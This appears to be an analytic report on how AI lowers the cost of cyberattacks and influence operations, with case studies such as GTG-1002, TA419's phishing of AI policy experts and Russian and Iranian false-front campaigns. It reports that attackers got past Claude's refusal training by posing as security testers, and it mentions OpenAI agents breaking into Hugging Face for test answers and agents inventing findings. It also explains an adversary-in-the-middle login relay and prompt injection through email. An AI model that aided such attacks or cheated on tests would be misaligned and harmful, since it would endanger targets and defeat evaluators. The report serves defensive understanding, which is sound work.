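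These results are dated because the models are from 2024. Later trials support them, though results varied widely between audiences. In 2025 Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, tested an AI agent against its own human experts on its customers' employees. The agent was 31 percent less effective than the experts in 2023 and 24 percent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt profits from concern about phishing, but the result was also unflattering to its own staff.

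Attackers still find it hard to get information that nobody has published. Kevin Surace, who runs a software-testing company, argues in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that to approach a target convincingly, an attacker needs experience of the people inside the organisation, such as knowing who defers to whom. This need for inside knowledge protects a bank better than it protects a campaign group whose website lists every employee, their projects and the conferences they will attend.

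### From the first entry to the stolen files

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of AI carrying out the later stages of an attack. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it a Chinese state operation. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

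People chose the targets. They also had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, which they did by posing as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

The group used Claude to scan a target's systems, look for a flaw and write code to exploit it. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, this took the AI one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. The AI saved the group skilled labour, and the group did not need rare tools because it relied overwhelmingly on open-source ones that any security tester can download. But even with a state's backing, it broke into only a handful of about 30 targets.

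Once inside, an intruder usually has to move from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable. Claude collected logins, tested which systems each one opened and mapped the network, while people decided whether it should enter the most sensitive systems. The hard part is staying unnoticed. Ersin Uzun, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Communications of the ACM that common AI attack tools were still "relatively blunt" and produced bursts of unusual activity. A company's security team can watch for these bursts, but a policy group with a dozen employees and nobody monitoring its network probably won't see them.

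AI worked with the least supervision when handling stolen data. In one case, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database, picking out the accounts with the most privileges and sorting the contents by their value to an intelligence service. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. The time saved matters especially in a hack-and-leak. Whoever published the East Anglia emails had thousands of documents to go through, and a small institution's archive may be just as long but not important enough for anyone to read by hand. A model can search ten years of messages for embarrassing sentences overnight, though it is harder for it to identify which sentence would hurt the institution most with a particular minister or donor.

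The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its claims. If people really did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, but checking would reduce that gain.

The evidence that GTG-1002 used AI is unusually good because Anthropic could see the requests to its own model. However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account against those requests, and Anthropic named none of the victims, so it is impossible to say how much the break-ins harmed them.

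GTG-1002 was also far from typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 percent had used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, and only 6.5 percent had used it to move through a victim's network. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, then either carried out the attack itself by other means or never got that far.

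That was beginning to change by the second half of the period. Attempts to list the user accounts on a compromised system became more common, while phishing and tool-building became less common. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent. The score measures how much AI helped an attacker and how much harm could follow. The three researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they left out accounts with too little detail to classify. Within the sample, an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, and some people with modest skills were getting a lot of help.

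### Ransomware, power plants and water systems

In late June 2026 someone used an AI agent to run most of a ransomware attack, which the security company Sysdig discovered and named JadePuffer. According to CyberScoop, the agent did not carry out every step of the operation, which included scouting the victim, stealing logins, encrypting files and delivering the ransom note. When one piece of attack code failed, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. A Sysdig specialist thought that someone with no ransomware skills could do the same.

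In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports the view of Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, that a human still directed the AI agent in the JadePuffer attack and looked distinctly unskilled. The attacker had kept no keys for unlocking the victim's files, and the model may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. The attack was therefore a poor way to make money, which counts against the idea that AI turns anyone into a competent criminal. But this kind of incompetence can make an attack worse for the victim. A professional gang normally wants to be able to restore the files, because victims stop paying gangs that can't. An amateur who forgets to keep the key destroys the files for good, and a small research group without backups could lose years of records.

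Other cases suggest that AI saves attackers time. Axios also describes an attack on cloud systems in which a lone hacker used AI to do in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks, according to the security company Sygnia. Such figures come from firms that sell protection, and they depend on the firms' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

State attacks have grown too. The Chinese groups that now attack more than twice as often mostly use DeepSeek, which is weaker than its leading American rivals. An attacker does not need the best model to make more attempts at the same success rate.

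The evidence about Iran is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety reports that Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant in July 2026 and that the plant shut down for four days. The attack and the damage are fairly clear, but the use of AI is only suspected. In August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers were attacking American infrastructure with AI-generated code. CISA did not name the hackers, but experts thought the same Iranian-backed group was a reasonable guess.

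Attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities in July, 30 of them in Minnesota. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that each facility serves so few people that a human team would once not have bothered to attack it, whereas AI can attack many of them in parallel. Small research groups and charities are similar to water facilities in that there are many of them, each offers an attacker little, and each has to arrange its own protection.

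### What models can do in tests

Reports of real attacks lag behind what AI can do because attackers hide their work and often use old models. Tests on simulated networks give an earlier signal. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, a nearly sixfold increase per year.

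Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even that trend. They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which take up to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure their limit. AISI had timed few experts on those tasks and warns that the estimates are uncertain.

AISI also builds "ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

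| Range | What the model faced | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (spring 2026) | Small, undefended network; the model starts with access | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (spring 2026) | Small, undefended network; the model starts with access | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | Stronger security controls and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

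In the earlier ranges, the designers had left a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the two successful models found routes that nobody had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Hiring an expert for the easier job in The Last Ones would cost $2,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour.

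Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from them. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore provides good evidence about c, which is now tiny for an attack that once needed a skilled team, but much weaker evidence about p against a company that monitors its network. Charities often have nobody watching their networks either, and they are unlikely to have had the security review that Zero Energy had, so in that respect the test was probably harder than a real attack on a charity.

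### How quickly the ability spreads

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. None of this works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. Its developer cannot withdraw it, and users can usually remove its training to refuse requests. Institutions therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with these companies' models, because attackers can then use the same abilities with no company monitoring them.

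AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI compared a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models and estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight models*). The two groups used different tests, so the higher estimate does not prove that the gap has widened. If the lag stays about this long, then around the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

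An attacker with easy targets can use a much cheaper AI model and lose little. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far through The Last Ones, but on individual tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost 28 cents and Claude cost $12.50.

Epoch AI has also shown that GLM-5.3, an open model, can turn published security repairs into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the repair can become public before users receive the update, so even careful users are exposed until it arrives. GLM-5.3 produced attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing a single click from the victim. An attacker can reuse the code, so an attack used on 10,000 targets would cost about ten cents per target.

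Walton told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude or ChatGPT than open models, because running a large open model takes expertise and expensive computers. Buying access to a model as a service reduces that obstacle, and underground markets already sell such services. By August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

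In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from adversaries. The agencies mostly repeated old advice: install updates faster, replace outdated systems, control who can log in and plan for a breach.

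### Old methods at a lower price

The advice is old, which supports the calmer view that AI mainly speeds up familiar methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that about 50 experts met in Washington in July 2025 and broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". One of them pointed out that criminals were making plenty of money without AI and had no reason to change. The meeting took place two months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002 and over a year before Zero Energy, so the experts' assessment no longer describes the present. The point about motive still holds for criminals whose existing methods pay well.

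In September 2026, companies were issuing a record number of software fixes, but attacks had not yet surged to match, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving automated hacking agents built to test defences. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing that wasn't already available, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

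The main exception is that AI products create some openings of their own. An assistant that reads a person's email can treat an instruction hidden in a message as if its user had given it. TechRepublic's *Five Eyes Warns AI Could Speed Cyberattacks Within Months* (2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that allowed a single crafted email to extract private data without the recipient doing anything. A small institution that connects an assistant to its whole archive to save staff time takes on this risk.

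Still, the NCSC is probably right about most attacks, but the consequences differ for large and small organisations. A ministry that already faces skilled attackers every day will see more of the same. A ten-person institute may never have faced one, because no skilled attacker thought it worth the time. An old method at a hundredth of the price is therefore a new threat to the institute. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that learning a dangerous skill used to take years among professionals, who also passed on their norms. AI gives the ability to people who never went through that, including those who have a grudge and no interest in money, for whom V can't be measured in money.

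Defenders also use AI to find flaws, spot odd behaviour and filter deceptive emails. In one month of 2026, the programmers of Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more for now, because defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely. An attacker can tolerate an agent crashing someone else's server, but a health agency cannot let an agent crash its own. Small institutions also benefit from defenders' AI when a supplier repairs software they use, provided that someone installs the update.

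## Have hackers targeted people who work on AI risk and AI policy?

Hackers have tried to break into the accounts of AI policy experts and, earlier, of people tied to a leading American AI organisation. The clearest case appears in *Hallucinating Credibility*, a report published on 1 October 2026 by Proofpoint, an American email security company. Proofpoint calls the hackers TA419 and considers them aligned with China. They targeted the accounts of people who study AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy.

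### The invitations

In February 2026, TA419 impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). People were publicly arguing about the military's use of Claude at the time, so a request from someone at Anthropic for an analyst's opinion would have seemed natural.

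From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, who had been principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Some emails invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a report on AI export controls and supply chains, supposedly for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Such requests are flattering but ordinary in AI policy, where people regularly join panels and comment on drafts, often for someone they have never met.

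The first email contained no malicious link and did not ask for a password, so a spam filter had little to detect. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes these emails as attempts to start a conversation and build trust. Only people who replied received a shortened link that promised more information, and by then they were probably expecting something to read.

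One of the Parker emails went to Alex Engler, who used to work at the White House and now runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. He told Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" and discovered the deception by checking with others in the field, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Parker knew of one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name.

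A small field makes this kind of impersonation both easier and riskier for the attacker. Many AI policy experts would recognise Parker's name and want to reply, but many also know someone who can ask her whether she sent the message. Colleagues who have heard about the deception may also ignore her next genuine invitation.

### How the fake sign-in page works

The link led through several redirects to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, with a list of documents to open. Clicking on one brought up what looked like a new browser window containing Microsoft's sign-in form. The window was actually drawn inside the page, so its address bar could display any address.

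The page carried out an adversary-in-the-middle attack, in which a fake sign-in page relays a real login and captures the resulting session. Normally, Microsoft checks the user's password and then, on a well-protected account, asks for a one-time code. If both are correct, it sends the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser presents with each later request to keep the user signed in. Anyone who copies that cookie can usually use the account without signing in.

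A one-time code works well against a thief who steals a password and tries it the next day, because the code has expired by then. It does not stop a relay, which works as follows:

1. The victim types a password into the fake page, and the attackers' server passes it to Microsoft.
2. Microsoft asks for a one-time code, and the fake page shows the victim the same request.
3. The victim enters the code, and the server passes it on while it is still valid.
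4. Microsoft accepts the login and issues the session cookie, which the attackers' server keeps.

The victim's only mistake is not noticing that the page is fake. The attackers can then read the account until the session ends or someone cancels it.

TA419 built its phishing page from an open-source kit and added its own software. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this software showed the hackers how far each victim had got and automatically ticked "Keep me signed in" so that the stolen session would last longer. Proofpoint advises organisations to use sign-in methods that a fake site cannot use, such as passkeys.

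Other attackers have similar tools. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a kit that relays Microsoft logins in the same way and displays the logo of the victim's employer. So a single professional hacker could probably have handled the technical side of TA419's operation. Fewer hackers would have known which names and topics would get a reply from a specialist in export controls.

### Who was behind it, and did they use AI?

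Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malicious software, its servers and its choice of targets, which matches the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, because other governments and many companies would also like early warning of American AI rules. Software and servers can be much stronger evidence if they match those used in earlier Chinese operations. But this was the first public report on TA419, so outside researchers had little chance to check the match.

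As Otto points out, the report does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters. Engler and Parker confirmed that someone had sent the false emails but could not confirm who. Parker thought Chinese involvement made sense, given the competition between the US and China over AI. The link to China is plausible, but the public evidence for it is much weaker than in the Hague case, where the Dutch caught Russian officers with their equipment.

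The case is good evidence of the hackers' motive and method, but not of AI use. Otto and Mascellino both describe the operation in detail, and neither mentions the hackers using AI.

The group would not have needed AI for a campaign this small. Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, and one person could write that many emails in a day. AI would make more difference to a larger campaign. In the 2024 trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, automated emails got as many clicks as emails written by human experts. A group with such a tool could approach hundreds of people, including junior researchers it would not otherwise spend time on.

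The count of fewer than ten includes only the targeting that Proofpoint could see, so the true number may be higher. The group was also active before the AI campaigns. Since at least April 2025, it has tried to steal passwords from people connected to think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. It also registered web addresses resembling those of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, and the World Economic Forum.

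Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers got into any account. The attempts are well established, but whether they did any damage is unknown.

### Earlier campaigns

In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent AI-themed emails from a free account to fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint found that the emails were meant to install malware that would give the hackers access to the recipients' devices, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Axios discussed the campaign in the context of trade-secret theft, whereas Proofpoint thought the 2026 targeting reflected "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

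In October 2024 OpenAI said that a group it suspected was based in China had sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, without success, and had also used ChatGPT for research and help with programming. OpenAI could see the group's requests to its model, so this is fairly direct evidence that hackers who targeted AI workers also used AI. It does not show that the attack depended on AI, and the target was an AI developer rather than an organisation that exists to reduce risk.

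In July and August 2025, another China-aligned group, TA415, posed as the US-China Business Council and as John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Proofpoint's *Going Underground*. It targeted people in government, think tanks and universities who worked mostly on trade, economic policy and relations with China. TA415 tried to open a hidden connection to the victim's computer through a legitimate programming tool, rather than using a false sign-in page. The Hacker News (2025), citing Proofpoint's analysis, reported that the purpose was probably to gather intelligence.

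Iranian and North Korean groups do this too. The law firm Paul Hastings lists an Iranian group that poses as journalists or scholars and sometimes invents several people who join the same email conversation. North Korea's Kimsuky has posed as reporters asking for comment. Foreign policy experts have dealt with such approaches for years, and TA419 extended the method to AI policy as the subject became more important to governments.

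Some of these hackers may be contractors. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* examines a similar impersonation campaign and suggests that the group behind it only broke into email accounts, perhaps under a Chinese government contract, while other groups carried out surveillance and harassment. If so, a victim cannot tell from the break-in whether someone will only read the stolen messages or pass them to people who want to discredit or frighten the victim.

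Attackers can also reach AI researchers through shared software and services. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a hacking test, and evaluators hold a lot of such material. If an evaluator stores unpublished test questions on an outside platform, a break-in there can ruin the test even if nobody attacks the evaluator. The uploads to RubyGems in May exposed a different weakness, which is that small groups depend on code libraries that volunteers maintain. Both incidents are evidence that people who work on AI risk are exposed to such attacks, but neither singled them out.

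### How close were the targets to catastrophic risk?

Proofpoint did not name the organisations that TA419 targeted, so it is impossible to say how many work on catastrophic risk. Engler's centre studies media, technology and democracy. The subjects Proofpoint lists partly overlap with AI safety. An expert on AI regulation may work on the loss of control over advanced systems, or on privacy and discrimination. Some people support export controls on advanced chips because the controls affect who can train the most powerful models, while others care mainly about trade or military advantage.

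A spy who wants to know what the American government will do next has little reason to care whether a group wants binding limits on AI for safety reasons or is concerned with competition against China. Both kinds of group may meet the same officials and read the same drafts, and a group's emails become more useful to a foreign government as its access grows. The TA419 campaigns largely support Ladish and Heim's 2022 reasoning about why AI governance researchers might become targets, but do not yet confirm their fear of successful break-ins.

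The TA419 case is much weaker evidence that hackers have targeted other institutions that work to reduce risk. A researcher who studies how neural networks work and has no connection to government has less of what TA419 seems to have wanted. Biosecurity groups hold different secrets and may have different enemies. The same false invitation would work on any of them with a change of subject, but that does not show that anyone has tried it.

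### Breaches that nobody announces

The public record is a poor guide to how often hackers break into small AI safety and biosecurity groups, because victims may not know they were hacked. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, the victim completes a real login with a correct password and code, so nothing seems wrong. The account's login records may show the hackers' later visits, but someone has to check them to notice.

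Victims who discover a breach have reasons to keep quiet. Announcing it can worry donors, make partners reluctant to share confidential work, and attract other hackers before the victim has fixed the problem. A group that depends on one funder might be especially wary of telling that funder.

The law does not always require hacked organisations to disclose the attack publicly. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach that puts people's personal data at risk, but telling a regulator does not make the breach public. American state breach laws mostly cover information such as social security and bank account numbers, so they may not apply to the theft of a draft policy paper. Security companies usually withhold victims' identities too, as Proofpoint did with TA419's targets.

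Publicly known cases may be a small fraction of actual break-ins. Suppose that hackers break into 40 small institutions, half of the institutions notice, and one in ten of those says so publicly. The public then hears of two cases. It would also hear of two cases if there were only two break-ins and both victims disclosed them. Without knowing how many breaches go unnoticed or unreported, nobody can tell which explanation is right, and a lack of public reports is not evidence of either safety or many hidden attacks.

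Silence also leaves other possible targets without a warning. Parker's contacts had spotted the false emails by early July, but Proofpoint published its report 12 weeks after the July campaign began and more than seven months after the February one. Anyone who received a similar invitation in August could only have been warned privately.

Some organisations do disclose attacks publicly. In 2025 ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published *China Targets*, an investigation of how Beijing threatens its critics abroad. ICIJ later found that someone was impersonating a reporter who worked with it. She reported the impostor to the Taiwanese authorities, and ICIJ investigated with help from Citizen Lab and published the results. But ICIJ specialises in exposing hidden conduct, and it had experts to help. A small charity that discovers an intruder in its email may not have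 the skills to investigate, or anyone it trusts enough to ask for help.

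## Does AI make influence operations cheaper, and does it make them work better?

To succeed, an influence operation has to produce content, get people to see it, and change what they think or what a government does. AI has made content much cheaper to produce, but its effect on the other two steps is harder to establish. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

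### Cheaper content

Before language models, a propagandist who wanted a hundred people to appear to share an opinion had to write a hundred versions of it, or paste the same text a hundred times and risk detection. A model can write the hundred versions in minutes, in different voices and languages. Propagandists post them from sockpuppets, which are social media accounts run under false identities. Using these accounts to present a sponsor's message as the spontaneous view of ordinary people is called astroturfing.

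Some of the best evidence from a real campaign comes from a propaganda website with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI tools. The site published more after the change, and on a wider range of subjects, though other changes at the site may explain part of this growth. Readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

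*Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), found that AI had mainly increased the speed and scale of campaigns, whereas many researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. The report called the resulting content "AI slop".

Propagandists also use AI for office work. DiResta gives the example of Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Her examples draw on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the influence operations in it used Anthropic's most capable models. Propaganda therefore seems to need less capable AI than advanced hacking does, and open-weight models are already good enough for much of it.

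Safety training makes some models less useful to propagandists. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, tested how often eight models produced misinformation when someone tried to trick them into it. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in about 6 percent of attempts and GPT-5 in 17 percent. An open model with its safety training removed did so in 80 percent. The test measured whether a model would write the text, and a propagandist would still have to find readers for it.

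### Swarms of AI personas

Older automated accounts mostly repeated a script. In January 2026, researchers warned in the journal *Science* about AI swarms, groups of AI agents that keep separate identities while working towards a shared aim. The agents can answer people, remember earlier exchanges and adjust to what they hear. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the paper's first author, says in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* that swarms test many versions of a message, measure the responses and "amplify the winners".

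Suppose a town is debating whether to allow a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. One operator runs three false personas in the town's online forum: a nurse who worries about leaks, a father who asks her sensible questions, and a former supporter of the laboratory who has changed his mind. A resident reading the exchange sees three strangers reach agreement. If the resident objects, the nurse persona can reply within seconds. The deception lies mainly in the apparent agreement, so it could work even if every fact in the posts were true.

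Swarms are also harder to detect than older networks because their posts don't have to match. But the *Science* paper is a warning rather than a measurement, and its last author, Jonas Kunst, says the team is "not predicting outcomes". Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a swarm that campaigned against a heart medicine for seven days and reached 85,000 people, but their account is better read as an illustration of the method than as a measured result.

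In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for the New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to run influence campaigns on social media. The agents ran on Chinese open-source models, usually with the safeguards turned off. They opened fake accounts on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages, with very little human involvement. The reporters' sources, who included unnamed American officials, called the campaigns crude. Agents can now do the work of running fake accounts, but that does not mean many people saw or believed the posts.

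### Fewer posts from Russian and Chinese accounts

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that inauthentic accounts promoting Russia or China on X posted about half as much in 2026 as in 2024. The company trained software to find these accounts, which are either automated or misrepresent who runs them. Their number fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no large rise. If propagandists were using AI mainly to flood social media, these accounts should have posted more.

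The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six, probably with the help of AI translation. More pro-Russian accounts also stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

The typical account got only one reaction, such as a like or a share, for every 3 to 50 posts. However, each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. Many of these reactions came from real people, though some came from other fake accounts.

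The method covers only X. It excludes "burner" accounts, which exist to spread a single story, and deep-cover accounts that post about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. A campaign against an American biosecurity group could easily use both kinds, since its operators would have no reason to bring up Russia or China.

Even among the accounts it looks for, the software finds only about five in six, and about one in seven of those it flags is a mistake. A more serious problem is that it identifies fake accounts partly by their behaviour. If AI helps them behave more like people, the software will miss more of them, and some of the apparent decline may be due to worse detection.

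The figures are still good evidence that long-running Russian and Chinese accounts on X have not flooded it with AI posts. They do not contradict the New York Times report, which also covered Iran, Israeli groups, other platforms and newly opened accounts.

### False fronts

A false front is an invented think tank, news site or journalist that makes a message seem credible. It mainly helps content get seen. Most people ignore a stranger's post, but an editor may publish an article by a stranger who seems to work for a research institute, and the article then reaches the outlet's regular readers.

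OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. A campaign breaks out when its content spreads beyond its own accounts to real audiences. A Category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform, while a Category 6 campaign leads to a policy change or a risk of violence. The scale measures how far a campaign spread and its consequences, so a campaign can score fairly high without changing anyone's mind.

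In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The institute's website claimed ties to famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

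At least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were on the institute's list but had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Meta found that the operators had also tried to plant fake papers by made-up authors on real academic websites. A fake institute could list a biosecurity researcher in the same way, and she could not deny the connection until she learned of it.

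According to the Council's summary, the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute. OpenAI reports a smaller role for ChatGPT, mostly writing social media posts to promote the site. OpenAI is the better source here because it can see what its own models produced, although the operators may also have used other companies' models. They could have copied the 34 articles without AI.

The institute's posts usually got few views, though some of the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3. It thought the institution the operators had built mattered more than the audience they had reached, because they could have reused it on a larger scale.

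On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced two more cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. In one, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they hired people in the region who apparently did honest research without knowing they were working for Russians. These employees gave the centre a real local staff, which a language model could not provide.

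The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

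Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it had given. The politician's reaction was real, but the claim that the operators had caused the school event came from their own reports, and OpenAI warned that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The operators were reporting their success to their bosses, so they had reason to exaggerate. AI also had little to do with the result, since the deception needed only a convincing email and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

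AI probably made more difference in the other October case. Operators in Iran used ChatGPT to polish long articles on the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors as seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though many of them may never have seen the articles. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI gave the articles a 4 on the Breakout Scale and the comments a 2.

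Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have found much harder a few years earlier. AI therefore helped them get past editors as well as write faster. But one persona posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone and where staff do not review posts beforehand.

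OpenAI concluded that both October operations closely resembled campaigns from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Of the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got their stories into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. For an institution that works on catastrophic risk, one plausible article in a specialist magazine may therefore be a bigger threat than thousands of hostile posts.

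### Text planted for AI assistants

People increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of reading the sources themselves, so a propagandist may try to get a claim into the assistant's answers. A model can absorb the claim from its training data or find it on the web while answering a question. The web route is much faster because the developer does not have to train a new model first.

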